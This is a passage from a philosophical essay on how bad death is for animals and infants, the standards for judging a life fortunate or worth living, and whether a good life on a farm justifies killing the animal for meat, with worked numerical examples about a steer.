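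Comparing death with disability is more troublesome. Suppose a permanent disability takes away half the value of each year. For a newborn, a lifetime of it counts as a loss of 80 × 0.5 = 40 units, while death counts as a loss of only 20, which would imply that the baby is better off dead. Millum answers that when the choice is whether this baby lives or dies, we should discount the disability in the same way as death. The disability then counts as a loss of 10, so life with it is better than death.

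But suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two sick newborns. Without it, one will go blind and the other will die. Millum assumes that blindness takes away half of each year's value. He counts it as a loss of 40, because that child will live either way and so will suffer the loss. Death counts as a loss of 20, so curing the blindness does twice as much good. Millum welcomes this result, though he adds that the dying baby may have a stronger claim because it is worse off. The result is hard to believe, since the parents of either child would choose blindness over death for their own baby.

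Animals raise a further problem. McMahan's *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* describes a case called Suffering Later, in which an animal will soon die painlessly unless we save it. If we do, it will have a few happy days, five neutral years and then weeks of intense suffering before it dies. Suppose the happiness is worth +5 and the suffering −20, and the animal has full ties to the next few days but ties of only 0.1 to its life in five years. Weighted by these ties, its future counts as 5 − 2 = +3, which implies that we should save the animal, although nobody who cared about it would.

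McMahan repairs the account by adding the common view that we have more reason to avoid starting miserable lives than to start happy ones. He thinks that continuing the life of an animal with no ties to its future is much like starting a new life, and that future misery counts in full for any animal, however weak its ties. The −20 then outweighs the +5, and we should let the animal die. But he admits that the repair doesn't work in a second case, where an animal must suffer moderately for a few days to gain ten happy years much later. If it has some ties to its future but they weaken with time, the account may still imply that it would be better to let it die. McMahan calls this implausible, but not highly implausible. Yet many owners put their dogs through painful operations for the sake of the years afterwards, and they seem to be right, so the life comparative account gives the better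 answer here.

According to Ehlert, the philosopher Hilary Greaves suspects that McMahan's account describes which deaths upset us most, not which are worst for the people who die. Ehlert thinks McMahan has since made clear that his account is about how bad a death is for the person who dies, but still prefers the life comparative account for setting priorities in health care. That account fits how Norway judges the severity of a disease, which is by counting the years of good life that patients lose. Someone could accept both accounts, using the life comparative account to measure what a death takes from a life and McMahan's to measure how much the victim had at stake at the time.

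### Whether death can harm a cow

If an animal had no ties to its future, its death would matter to it no more than the prevention of a similar animal's birth. Some philosophers use this idea to argue that we can replace animals. McMahan doubts that farm animals lack such ties entirely. He thinks pigs have stronger ties to their futures than cows do, and cows have stronger ties than chickens. Even a cow's pleasure in eating over the next month might outweigh the extra pleasure that people would get from eating beef instead of a vegetarian meal.

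Velleman denies that death harms cows at all. He thinks nothing can be good in itself for an individual that can't care about it, and a cow can care about how it feels now but not about its life as a whole. Its good moments therefore don't add up, just as the oyster's might not, so dying early can't leave it with a smaller total. An early death also can't spoil the cow's life story, because the cow can't care about that story.

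Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, asks us to compare two futures for a cow, one in which people torture it until it dies and one in which it is happy and free. If a stretch of a cow's life has no value for the cow, neither future is better for it, which can't be right. Velleman could say that we should still prevent the torture because each moment of it is bad for the cow. But then each happy moment would also seem worth having for the cow's sake, and killing the cow takes all those moments away.

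Bradley suggests that Velleman's principle is true only of value that a whole has beyond the value of its parts. It is good for a class to be happy, even though a class can't care about anything, because the happiness is good for each pupil. A cow's life can be good in the same way, because its moments are good. The cow may lack the further value that comes from a story of struggle and success, but that value is at most one of the things that death takes from a human being.

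Other philosophers think that the cow lacks the right kind of desire. Belshaw says that death is bad only for those who want to go on living, by which he means those with a categorical desire. Such a desire isn't conditional on being alive, so it can give them a reason to stay alive. By contrast, a patient who is tired of life may want painkillers only on condition that she is still alive tomorrow. Bradley imagines a cow that sees some grass and is walking towards it when a cannonball kills it. It is hard to believe that the cow wanted the grass only on condition that it stayed alive. Even if it did, death deprived it of the satisfaction of eating. Death also prevents an animal from forming new desires and satisfying them, so the desires it has when it dies can't be all that matters.

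Ruth Cigman sets a higher standard, on which death can be a misfortune only for someone who understands what death is. This would mean that death isn't bad for a toddler. Bradley replies that something can be bad for an individual who doesn't understand why it is bad. He allows that a cow's death may be less bad than a human's, if cows have fewer desires about the future or weaker ties to it, but he thinks it can still be very bad for the cow. He leaves open whether that makes killing the cow wrong, because someone might argue that cows lack the moral status that would make the harm matter.

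## Comparing a life with what it could have been

The steer lost 75 units by dying at two and got only a sixth of the good balance it could have had. Anyone who thinks this makes its life poor must be comparing it with a standard, such as the life cattle can normally have or the best life this steer could have had.

### How well off and how fortunate

On most theories, a contented dog has less well-being than a typical human being, because it can't have goods like scientific knowledge. A woman whose life contained only as much good as the dog's would be very badly off, yet we think the dog is doing well. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) explains this by separating how well off an individual is, which depends on the amount of good in its life, from how fortunate it is, which depends on how that amount compares with a standard. The dog has low well-being but is fortunate because its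 life is good for a being of its nature.

McMahan first drew the distinction to answer a question about justice. Many people think that society owes extra help to those who are badly off. If having a low level of well-being were enough to count as badly off, we would owe dogs compensation for not being human. *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* repeats a story about McTaggart, who reportedly left his cat asleep in his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat. Most of us don't pity cats for this, so McMahan concludes that justice is concerned with how fortunate individuals are.

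Not everyone agrees that the dog has less well-being. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, reviewed by Faria (2024), Tatjana Višak argues that a happy mouse can be as well off as a happy human. She thinks pleasure evolved to guide each animal among the options open to it, so it probably has much the same range in every species. But she also thinks well-being adds up over time, so a happy cat gets less out of life than an equally happy human who lives much longer. She sees no point in worrying about this, since we can't extend a cat's natural lifespan, but Faria points out that one day we might be able to. McMahan's simpler answer is that a cat with a full cat's life isn't unfortunate.

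### What is normal for the species

The most familiar standard is the species. On this view, an individual is fortunate if its life is near the best that the mental abilities typical of its species allow. We also take some account of how other members of the species actually fare. If we relied on the average life alone, nobody would count as unfortunate in a period when nearly everyone lived briefly and miserably. By the species standard, as most people would agree, the contented dog does well and a person born with severe cognitive impairment does badly, even if both have the same level of well-being.

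McMahan's first counterexample is an infant born without the upper part of the brain, who will never be conscious. The infant falls further below the human norm than anyone else, but cannot be unfortunate, any more than a plant can. A defender of the standard could reply that it applies only to individuals capable of well-being.

This reply doesn't help with the case of the Superchimp, in which scientists give a newborn chimpanzee a gene therapy and it grows up with the mind of a ten-year-old child. Some years later, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives on contentedly among the others. By the species standard, it is now doing as well as they are. But if a ten-year-old child lost the same abilities, we would think the child was badly off, and it seems arbitrary to judge the two so differently.

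McMahan then supposes that the enhanced chimpanzees breed and come to outnumber the ordinary ones. The species norm rises, so the ordinary chimpanzees become unfortunate although nothing in their lives has changed. We can't avoid this by calling the enhanced animals a new species. They can breed with the others, and the same reasoning would wrongly place people with severe heritable impairments in a different species from the rest of us. These cases count heavily against the species standard. Species membership depends on ancestry, and it is hard to see why a change in an animal's relatives should make its own life go worse for it.

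### The individual's own abilities

McMahan therefore looks for a standard in the individual's own nature. The standard can't be the individual's present abilities, because if a stroke had left Bertrand Russell with the mind of a contented dog, he might have been doing as well as his remaining abilities allowed, but he would still have been terribly unfortunate. McMahan thinks the same stroke would have been a smaller misfortune for a much less intelligent man, even if the two were equally content afterwards.

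One remedy is to use the highest abilities the individual has ever had as the standard. But an infant whose mind stops developing because of brain damage never had higher abilities, so it would not count as unfortunate even at the age of thirty. The standard therefore has to include abilities that the individual had the potential to develop by now. McMahan counts only intrinsic potential, whose physical basis is already present in the individual. Otherwise, as soon as someone invented a gene therapy that could give chimpanzees human minds, every untreated chimpanzee would be falling short of its potential. He admits that the line is hard to draw, because all potential needs something from outside, such as food.

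| Case | Normal for the species | Highest abilities so far | Abilities and intrinsic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contented dog | not unfortunate | not unfortunate | not unfortunate |
| The Superchimp after its brain damage | not unfortunate | unfortunate | unfortunate |
| A person whose mind stopped developing after brain damage in infancy | unfortunate | not unfortunate | unfortunate |
| A contented person born with severe cognitive impairment | unfortunate | not unfortunate | not unfortunate |

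The last row is the hardest to accept. Two infants have the same abilities and prospects, but one was born with a severe impairment and the other suffered brain damage after birth. On McMahan's view, only the second is unfortunate. He defends this with a case in which doctors can either repair the second infant's brain or enhance the first's, but not both, and he thinks the repair is more important. Many people would toss a coin, since each child would gain the same life.

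McMahan narrows the gap between the infants by further claiming that missing out on good things can be a grave misfortune only for someone whose mind is, or has been, well developed. He thinks an infant is "too shallow a vessel" to contain so great a loss, so the damaged infant is only slightly more unfortunate than the other. Similarly, he thinks babies who die soon after birth are neither fortunate nor gravely unfortunate.

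The hard case at the other end is a gifted person with an ordinary life. Suppose Einstein reached a level of 60 but could have reached 100, while a man of modest abilities reached 50 but could have reached 55. Einstein fell short by 40 and the other man by 5. If justice favours whoever has fallen further short, we should help Einstein first, although he is better off. McMahan finds this repugnant. He replies that we also judge people's fortune by comparing them with one another, and by that measure Einstein does better. He thinks the two comparisons may not combine into a single verdict.

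Breeding raises another problem for any standard based on an animal's own constitution. A fast-growing meat chicken may be doing nearly as well as its body allows. By such a standard, it would hardly be unfortunate, although its life, as we saw, probably contains more bad than good. We also need to weigh the good against the bad to judge whether its life was good for it.

### Putting potential into the value of a life

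McMahan separates how fortunate someone is from how much good their life contains. Masny's *Wasted Potential* (2022) instead proposes a Dual Theory, on which a life's personal value (how good it is for the person living it) depends on both their well-being and how far they realise their potential.

His main example is Sophie Germain, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century. She had close relationships, refined pleasures and important achievements, but because she was a woman, the École Polytechnique refused to admit her and other mathematicians regularly ignored her work. Masny feels that her life was heartening but also tragic for her. He imagines that her sister Angelique had just as much well-being but no gift for mathematics. In his view, Sophie's life was worse for her than Angelique's was for Angelique.

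Masny takes a person's potential to be the highest well-being they could in fact have reached without a significant change to their constitution. Losing a talent in an accident therefore doesn't change someone's potential. He rejects the best life open to the species as the standard, using the example of Billy, a boy with a severe cognitive impairment who is becoming attached to his brother. This bond is probably as good a relationship as Billy could have, and Masny thinks the life is therefore better for him than it would be for a boy without the impairment. He also rejects what someone could easily have achieved, because prejudice made it very hard for Germain to achieve more, and what she believed she could achieve, because other people's low expectations probably led her to underestimate herself.

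With w for well-being and p for potential, we can write his preferred version as

V = w − k(p − w)

where k is the weight on unrealised potential. Masny doesn't give k a value, and k = 1 is the simplest choice. He rejects the alternative of adding a bonus for realised potential, because a life containing nothing except a little pain could then be worth living for someone with very low potential. The cost of subtracting is that a life with more good than bad in it may not be worth living. He accepts this, and gives the example of a human being who lives the short, monotonous life of a pet mouse.

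### Three puzzles

Masny argues that the Dual Theory solves three puzzles, one of them about animals. If we set a single low bar for a life worth living, a mouse-like life would be worth living for a typical human. If we set a single high bar, no animal would have a life worth living, and we might have a reason to let their species die out. Suppose instead that we set the bar at 0 for humans and −10 for animals. Then Ada, a woman at −1, does not have a life worth living, but Fido, a dog at −9, does. Yet Ada has more well-being, so someone who cares about equality would have a reason to take from her and give to him. On the Dual Theory, one bar is enough. A mouse can realise most of its potential at a level of well-being where a human realises hardly any, so that level can make a life good for the mouse and bad for the human.

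But the low bar is easier to accept than Masny suggests. An actual human who lived like a mouse would be lonely and bored, which would lower their well-being. If we imagine that they feel only mild contentment instead, their life is not obviously bad for them, though it is certainly far worse than the life they could have had.

The next puzzle is why a life that improves seems better than one that declines. Masny compares two careers with the same total well-being. In the first, a philosopher writes a brilliant article soon after graduate school and never matches it. In the second, he starts with an ordinary article and his work steadily improves. The early success shows that he could already write brilliantly, so the weaker work that follows wastes his ability. In the second career, he may have been doing his best all along. We find it less sad when mathematicians and athletes peak young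 because their abilities decline too.

This explanation works only if potential changes over time. If the philosopher has one fixed maximum for his whole life, both careers fall short of it by the same amount, and the theory ranks them equally. But if potential at any moment depends on the abilities a person has developed so far, someone who never bothers to develop any wastes very little potential.

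Masny explains why death is bad by treating an early death as one more way of leaving potential unrealised. He writes that "being run over by a bus is like failing to catch a bus", though usually far worse. But the theory counts the missed years twice. With k = 1 and a potential of 90, the steer's life is worth 15 − 75 = −60. Had it lived to 12, its life would have been worth 90. Dying early therefore lost it 150, although the years it missed would have contained only 75 units of net good.

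### Objections to counting potential

Fletcher (2024), in *Not Living My Best Life*, argues that we can explain our mixed feelings about Germain with two separate judgements, that her life was good and that it could have been much better. The Dual Theory merges these judgements into one number, so it explains the mixed feelings no better. Masny replies to this kind of explanation that learning about Billy's impairment seems to change how good his life is for him. It may instead change what we hope for him and whether we think anyone has let him down.

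Fletcher then imagines Megan, who has a good life before football exists. Nobody knows it, but she could have been the greatest player ever. Her twin, Twegan, is the same except for a small difference that would have stopped her playing well. Their friend Fregan has slightly more well-being than either twin. The table gives Fletcher's figures and adds the steer's two possible lives.

| Life | Well-being | Potential | Unrealised | Value on the Dual Theory |
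|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | 10 | 25 | 15 | −5 |
| Twegan | 10 | 12 | 2 | +8 |
| Fregan | 12 | 20 | 8 | +4 |
| The steer, killed at 2 | 15 | 90 | 75 | −60 |
| The steer, dying at 12 | 90 | 90 | 0 | +90 |

On the Dual Theory, Twegan has the best of the three human lives and Megan's isn't worth living. Fletcher thinks Fregan's is the best and the twins' lives are equally good. This is more plausible, since it would be strange to pity Megan because of a sport that nobody had invented. Fletcher adds that if Masny were right, we could almost never know whether anyone's life had gone well, because we would have to know the best life they could have had. Masny replies that no theory lets us calculate exactly how well a life is going. But we can often tell that a life contains much more good than bad, which is far easier than working out the best life the person could have had.

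Masny accepts that if someone's life will go the same way regardless, it is better for them to have been born with less potential. He thinks this explains why the basketball player Michael Jordan, who regretted retiring when he might have won a seventh championship, would be glad to learn that he never could have won it. But the news would also end a painful regret, which is reason enough to be glad.

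Giving unrealised potential less weight doesn't remove the basic problem. We can rewrite the formula as V = (1 + k)w − kp. If an individual's potential is fixed, the last term is a constant, so it changes where zero falls but not which of two possible lives is better for that individual. With k = 1, the steer's life is worth −90 before anything has happened to it and rises to −60 by the age of two. On Brown's test, which compares a life with shorter versions of itself, this is still a good life because it gets steadily better.

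The moved zero also has terrible results for people who die young. Suppose a girl could have had 80 years at 1 unit a year. With k = 1, if she dies at 39 after the best possible life up to then, her life is worth 39 − 41 = −2. With k = 0.1, her life still has negative value if she dies at seven, since 7 − 7.3 = −0.3. For any positive k, however small, some short and perfectly happy lives count as not worth living.

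Masny mentions a gentler formula, V = w²/p, under which a life with a positive balance is never bad. The steer's short life would then be worth 225/90 = 2.5. The formula can't be used for bad lives, because squaring −15 also gives 225. Masny prefers the simpler version because the gentler one doesn't solve the puzzle about animals. Zhou (2024), in *Well-being, Meaning, and Wasted Potential*, argues that wasted potential is really lost meaning. This account fits Germain's mathematics well, but it would give us no reason to think worse of a steer's life.

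### Why missing good is not a bad

The steer's +15 already leaves out the good in its missing years, so subtracting those years makes sense only if missing them was a further bad, as Masny thinks. Otherwise we make the same mistake as a teacher who gives a student 70 points for 70 correct answers out of 100, then takes off another 30 for the ones the student missed. That student would get 40, and a student with 40 correct answers would get −20.

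Wilkinson and Zayegh (2020) argue in *Valuing life and evaluating suffering in infants with life-limiting illness* that a missing year of happiness already means less good in a life, so counting it as a bad too would count the loss twice. They discuss Esther, a baby with a severe brain malformation and a damaged bowel. Surgery could prolong her life, but they assume that she will die in childhood and never develop beyond the mind of an infant. On their view, whether the surgery is good for her depends on the good and bad in the life it would give her, not on how much better a healthy child's life would be.

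A lack of good can still make a life bad on balance. If the steer's two years had contained 4 units of good instead of 20, with the same 5 units of bad, its life would have been worth 4 − 5 = −1. Wilkinson and Zayegh think this matters for babies because they have few goods to offset their distress. They consider a healthy baby who dies suddenly at six weeks. Between one and three months, babies cry for about two hours a day on average, and some whose parents seek help cry for more than five. They also enjoy being held and form an intense bond with their parents. Wilkinson and Zayegh don't know whether such a life is good on balance, but think it is at best mildly positive. That seems right, though crying may be a poor guide to how much a baby suffers.

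Wilkinson and Zayegh are more confident about a very premature baby who dies after four hard months in intensive care. They think this baby's life was clearly bad. Doctors could still have been right to begin treatment if they didn't know that the baby would die. Suppose there was a one in five chance of a life worth +60, and otherwise a short life worth −5. The expected value of treatment was then 12 − 4 = +8. Wilkinson and Zayegh think it would have been wrong to start if the doctors had known that the baby would die.

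Esther's impairment makes her prospects harder to judge. It rules out achievement and much understanding, but these are again missing goods. It might dull pleasure and pain equally, or it might spare her sources of distress such as dread. Wilkinson and Zayegh also suggest that at very low levels of consciousness, a person may still feel pain but not pleasure. They compare this with a lightly anaesthetised patient, who may feel pain during surgery but is unlikely to feel anything pleasant. The comparison is weak, because surgery is painful and nobody is trying to give the patient pleasure. They think Esther's life could still be good on balance if she suffered little. But doctors may find her pain hard to detect, and sedating her enough to remove it may also remove her pleasures.

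Missing out on a good sometimes also involves something bad. A dying ten-year-old who longs to become a vet may grieve that he never will, and some desire theorists would count the frustrated desire itself as bad for him. A newborn has no such plans, and as far as we know, neither does a steer.

### How good a life must be to be worth starting

According to *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, "better off dead" means that a life is so terrible that it is no longer a good to the one who lives it. We can usually ask an adult whether this is true of them, but other people have to judge for infants, as they do for cattle, because infants don't understand the choice between living and not living.

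Bayne thinks, roughly, that a life is worth starting if its goods will outweigh its harms. Steinbock, in *Wrongful Life and Procreative Decisions*, sets a higher standard. She thinks it is wrong to create a child whose life will be full of suffering that nobody can relieve, or empty of everything that makes life worth living. Few lives are that bad, but she argues it is also wrong to create someone who is unlikely to have a minimally decent life, meaning one in which they can satisfy certain important interests. Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, goes further, arguing that every child faces such a high risk of severe harm that even a life worth living is not worth starting.

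The strongest argument for a higher standard comes from a life with, say, 51 units of good and 50 of bad. Its balance is +1, but most people would hesitate to start it, partly because we can't predict lives that precisely. If our estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, there is nearly an even chance that the true balance is below zero, so it makes sense to leave a margin. Vance could add that people may accept risks for themselves that they may not impose on a child. These are good reasons for prospective parents to be cautious, but they don't show that a life with a balance of +1 is bad for the person who has it.

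A higher bar is harder to defend if it depends on how long the life could have been. Suppose a couple know that their child would inherit a disease and die at 30, after a happy life worth +30. That life would be good for the child and worth continuing at every age until the illness. Bayne's point about choosing between possible children implies that this would be true even if the couple had reason to prefer a different child who would live to 80.

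The steer's +15 meets a standard set at zero, and one set at +10 to allow for error. It fails a standard set at half of what the animal could have had, which would be 45. But a breeder could meet that standard by producing cattle that die of a genetic disease at two. If one of them had the same 20 units of good and 5 of bad, it would have had as good a life as it could, but its life would be no better for it than the steer's was.

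## Whether a short good life makes up for being killed

Unlike a breeder whose cattle die of a genetic disease at two, the farmer could have let the steer live, so he has something to justify. He might say that he gave the animal a good life and that this makes up for ending it. In steps, the argument is:

1. The steer's life was good for it on balance.
2. The steer would not have existed without the practice of raising cattle and killing them for beef.
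3. A practice does not wrong an individual if it gives that individual a life that is good on balance and that it would not otherwise have had.
4. So the farmer did the steer no wrong overall by killing it.

The third premise is about a whole practice, while the conclusion is about one act within it. Much of the dispute is over whether a claim about the practice can support a claim about the act.

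### From Stephen's pig to Zangwill's duty

The philosopher D. G. Ritchie asked in 1895 whether a world of vegetarians would contain any well-kept sheep or cattle. A year later the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Stephen also remarked that although the pig dies early, it "makes a good bargain of it" (quoted in Heikkinen 2025, *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*). Henry Salt called this reasoning "the logic of the larder" and mocked it in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914) as "an imaginary ante-natal choice in an imaginary ante-natal condition".

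Jeremy Bentham had already defended eating animals in 1789, but on different grounds. In a passage quoted in Delon's *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, he wrote that animals "are never the worse for being dead". If that were true, the pig would lose nothing by being killed, so the farmer would have nothing to make up for and Stephen's argument would not matter.

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave the argument a utilitarian form in the 1990s. He thought we wrong an animal only if we harm it overall, and that a short happy life is better for it than no life. He said he would rather be a trout on a small English fish farm than be almost any wild fish or never exist. Deininger (2022), in *The problem of justifying animal-friendly animal husbandry*, quotes him on the contented pigs he passed on walks near his home, which nobody would have kept without a market for bacon.

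Hare added that an action is wrong if any alternative has a better balance of good over harm. For the steer alone, being spared would have been better, giving it a life worth +90 instead of +15. But Hare adds up the good in all lives, human and animal, and a farm that keeps every steer for 12 years has room for fewer steers, so he can still defend the farmer.

Nick Zangwill goes further in "Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat" (2021). He argues that people and farm animals have benefited one another for thousands of years, and that this history creates duties, much as a friendship does, including a duty to keep eating the animals. The duty covers only animals with good lives, which he estimates account for at least 5 per cent of meat production, and other considerations may outweigh it. Kappes points out in *Feeding Trolls* (2022) that this conclusion is far weaker than Zangwill's title suggests,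 and that it gives him no grounds for calling vegans "selfish free riders".

### Two ways to offset a death

Delon distinguishes two ways in which a good life might offset an early death. A short happy life may be better for the animal than no life, or the animal's loss may remain uncompensated but be outweighed by larger gains elsewhere in the world. Stephen's argument is of the first kind, since the pig that is killed is also the one that benefits from having lived. Hare starts with what is good for the animal but finally relies on the total good in the world, which includes the pleasure of the people who eat the beef and the life of any steer that replaces the dead one.

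According to Delon, anyone who claims that the good in an animal's own life makes up for its death must show that death does the animal little harm. This seems too strict. The +15 already leaves out the lost years, so Stephen could accept that the steer lost 75 units by dying and still maintain that the practice as a whole gave it 15.

Benefits to others don't compensate the steer. If a thousand diners enjoy the beef, that might make the killing worthwhile for the world, but it gives the steer nothing in return for the ten years it loses. The farmer's claim to have done right by this steer therefore depends on the first kind of offsetting, in which the benefits go to the steer itself.

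### Whether the animal had a good life and owed it to the practice

The first premise is true of the steer if its pain counts for less than four times its pleasure. It is false of many real animals. Podgorski, in *The Diner's Defence*, writes that American laying hens can have as little as 67 square inches each, too little to spread their wings. He thinks beef cattle are the best candidates for a good life, since a typical American beef animal grazes for about seven months, roughly half its life. But it is also branded, dehorned and castrated.

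The balance also has to include transport and slaughter. Deininger doubts that ordinary slaughter is ever free of distress, since cattle and pigs probably suffer when workers separate them from their group. Zangwill answers that a few bad moments at the end can't cancel all the good that came before. On the balance account, he is right about an animal with a good life, because the last day is one entry in the sum. If that day lowered the steer's total by 3 units, its life would still be worth +12.

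The second premise is plausible too. Kavka notes in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that who will exist depends heavily on the conditions under which parents conceive. The same is true of cattle. If the farmer had not been raising beef, he would have bred a different animal at a different time, or none.

Zangwill claims more broadly that large numbers of animals can benefit only if we kill and eat them. Kappes replies with a rough calculation. About 40 billion farm mammals and birds are alive at any moment. If 5 per cent of them have good lives, that is 2 billion, and we could give as many animals good lives if one person in four kept one more pet. This is a good answer to the claim that we owe it to animals in general to eat them. But the pets would be different animals, and a particular steer raised for beef would still not have existed without the beef trade.

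However, the steer's existence depended on the farmer's decision to breed its parents, not on the killing, which came more than two years later.

### Slaves and children

Salt's first objection was that the argument compares existence with nothing. Someone who already exists may be glad to exist, but he thought it was nonsense to say that the unborn would gain by existing. This objection weakens Stephen's picture of a bargain more than it weakens the third premise, because, as we saw, a life can be good for an individual without being better for it than never existing. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, thinks this is true of contented farm animals.

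Heikkinen suggests that the argument needs only the even weaker claim that the animal's life is not worse for the animal than never existing, which is hard to deny of any life with a positive balance. But if the argument claims only this, the animal merely has no complaint about having been born, and the farmer has no benefit to weigh against the killing.

Salt's other objection was that the same reasoning would excuse breeding slaves. It would also allow parents to treat their children almost however they liked, since the children owe them their lives. Gregory Kavka's best-known example is similar. In the version Kazez gives in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), a couple who want a yacht agree to conceive a child and hand him over to a man as a slave for $50,000. They can't withdraw once they have signed. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the boy grows up with a life worth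 living. He doesn't wish he had never been born, though he would be much better off free.

The first two premises are true of this boy. His life is good on balance, and he would not have existed without the contract. If the third premise were true of people, nobody would have wronged him. Podgorski makes the same point with an imaginary culture in which parents raise two children lovingly and then have more only to beat them. They kill these extra children when they are old enough to fight back. The beatings are rare enough that the extra children are glad to be alive, but this plainly doesn't excuse the parents.

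Defenders of meat usually reply that humans have rights that animals lack. Zangwill grounds these rights in our ability to reason about our own thoughts, and the philosopher Loren Lomasky also appeals to rights. Podgorski thinks this makes the argument precarious. If animals don't matter morally, the argument is unnecessary, and if they do, it works only if they differ from us in exactly the way that would stop it from applying to people. Heikkinen adds that once someone has established such a difference, that difference alone could probably justify eating meat.

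McMahan agrees that there is a difference between animals and people. Most people would accept painlessly killing a chimpanzee if its organs would save two five-year-old children, but not killing another five-year-old to save them. He concludes that animals lack the rights that protect people from being used this way. So he can't condemn the farmer simply by comparing him to a slave-breeder, and he relies instead on what the steer would lose by being killed.

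### The killing as a separate act

McMahan calls the humane version of meat-eating "benign carnivorism". It is kinder than the steer's farm because its animals live out a considerable part of their natural lifespan before they die painlessly. He grants that the practice as a whole is good for them but denies that this justifies the killing. By the time the farmer has to decide whether to kill the animal, it exists and has an interest in going on living. His having created it is no longer relevant, since otherwise parents could justify killing their children by saying they were only taking back what they gave.

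Bramble (2016), in *The Case Against Meat*, similarly separates bringing animals into existence from how they are treated. He thinks the harm comes from the treatment, because the same animals could have had better lives. Kreutz, in *No, We Don't Owe It To The Animals to Eat Them*, imagines someone who breeds puppies, gives them a good life and then burns them as firewood. The puppies exist because the breeder intended to use them as fuel, but that doesn't make it permissible to burn them.

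McMahan argues that a good plan doesn't justify every act in it. He compares raising cattle for beef with nuclear deterrence. It may be right to threaten retaliation if the threat is likely to prevent an attack, but if the enemy attacks anyway, annihilating its population would serve no purpose. The comparison is imperfect, because killing the steer does provide beef and keep the farm in business, so that more cattle can live. McMahan replies that animals that don't yet exist have no interest in being created. The farmer can still appeal to the impersonal value of their lives, but then he is no longer claiming that the steer itself had a fair deal.

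We still have to weigh the steer's interest against the diners'. McMahan imagines an animal that provides one meal each for twenty people. If they spare it, each loses only the extra pleasure of eating meat instead of a well-cooked vegetarian dish, which lasts a few minutes. He finds it scarcely credible that this outweighs the pleasure the animal would get from several more years of eating, even if we discount those years heavily because the animal has weak psychological ties to its future.

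A steer feeds many more than twenty people, so the comparison is closer. If it provides 1,000 meals, each diner would have to gain 0.075 units by choosing beef to match a loss of 75 units. The steer gains that much in about three and a half days. If weak ties reduce the steer's stake to 15 units, each diner would have to gain only 0.015 units, which the steer gains in about eighteen hours. Someone who thinks human pleasures are much more intense than a steer's might believe a diner gains that much, but for most meals the difference between beef and a good alternative is surely smaller.

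The farmer might add that domestic cattle released into the wild would suffer hunger and disease, so a painless death is kinder. McMahan answers that anyone who creates a dependent animal for his own purposes takes on a duty to care for it. This duty makes sparing the steer expensive, but the farmer knew that when he bred it.

Zangwill thinks McMahan is wrong to set history aside. He imagines a farm animal that miraculously gains the power to reason and speak for an hour and uses it to protest against being eaten. Zangwill would call it a free rider, because it has benefited from a practice and now refuses to do its part, like someone who uses public services but avoids taxes. If every animal escaped, there would be no animals of its kind to benefit.

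This reply has two weaknesses. First, the animal never agreed to any terms, and if it is like the steer, the farmer wants 75 units in return for 15. Few of us would think such a tax fair. Second, Zangwill says that the ability to reason gives human beings rights that forbid killing them for their own good. An animal that can argue for its life would seem to have the same rights, at least during that hour.

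Deininger rejects the idea that a happy life cancels the harm of slaughter. He compares the farmer with a castaway who has to hunt and fish to survive. The castaway has excellent reasons to kill, but the animals still lose their lives, a loss Deininger calls a "moral residual". He thinks serious health reasons might justify eating meat from well-kept animals, but the pleasure of eating it doesn't. On his view, the steer loses the 75 units even if killing it is justified.

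### Animals that die on schedule

The separate-acts reply works only if killing an animal is a separate act from creating it. McMahan therefore imagines a breed of animal whose genes make it die painlessly and in good health at the age when its meat tastes best. The farmer would create the animals, keep them contented and collect their bodies. He would never have to act against an animal's interests, and none of the animals could have lived longer. McMahan finds it hard to see what would be wrong with this.

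A steer of this breed and the one that the farmer kills both have lives worth +15. If we measure the first steer's loss against the life it would have had without the gene, both may have lost 75 units by dying at two, so their deaths could be equally bad for them. They differ only in that nobody took those years from the first steer after it had begun to exist. McMahan's objection to ordinary farming is therefore to what the farmer does, not to how much good the animal's life contains.

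McMahan doubts his own verdict because he would reject the same scheme for people. Suppose we created a limited number of people who would die at fifty, leaving healthy organs that could save others. Their lives would be well worth living, and nobody would kill them. Nobody seems to have a right to the chance of a longer life, since it isn't wrong to have a child who will die at fifty if any child one could have would inherit the same condition. The scheme might be wrong because it creates a group whose lives are deliberately shorter than everyone else's, or because it creates people for the sake of others, but McMahan finds none of these explanations fully satisfying. According to Heikkinen, he later said in an interview that he still didn't know whether eating meat is wrong.

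### The diner and the farmer

Podgorski accepts the objection to the farmer but thinks it doesn't apply to the farmer's customers. He grants that animals have the same moral status as people, that death is as bad for them as it is for us, and that buying meat leads farmers to raise and kill more of them. A single purchase usually changes nothing, but if one in every 10,000 chickens sold leads farmers to raise another 10,000, each purchase adds about one chicken on average. Rising prices reduce the effect somewhat. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk estimate that each extra pound of meat eaten raises production by 0.68 to 0.76 pounds.

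He then asks what each party could have done differently. Suppose a shopper's purchase of pork leads a farmer to breed a pig called Dickey, who has a life worth living and dies early. The farmer could have bred Dickey and then spared him. The shopper could not have spared him, because Dickey would never have existed if she had not bought the pork. So Dickey has a complaint against the farmer but not against the shopper.

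Podgorski tests this with a human case. You are about to buy a chocolate bar when an infallible oracle tells you that the purchase will set off a chain of events leading to the birth of a boy called Theodore. His family will abuse him and he will die young, but his life will be worth living. Podgorski thinks you may buy the chocolate. If Theodore were going to exist anyway and your purchase would only add to the abuse, buying it would clearly be wrong. The chain of causes is equally long in both cases, so distance from the harm can't explain the difference.

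This defence requires only that the animal's life not be worth less than zero, however much the animal loses by dying. It therefore applies to the shopper whether the steer's life was worth +15 or +1. It covers only reasons based on harm to the animal. Podgorski leaves open that buying meat may be wrong because it damages the environment or makes the buyer complicit in what the farmer does.

The couple in Kavka's case are in much the same position as the shopper. Before they signed, their only alternative was for the boy never to exist, and afterwards they could not free him. By the separate-acts reply, the master acts wrongly because he could release the boy on any day, but the reply doesn't apply to the couple. If the couple also acted wrongly, an act can be wrong even though the person it creates has a good life and the agent could not have given that person a better one.

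### Three objections to the diner's defence

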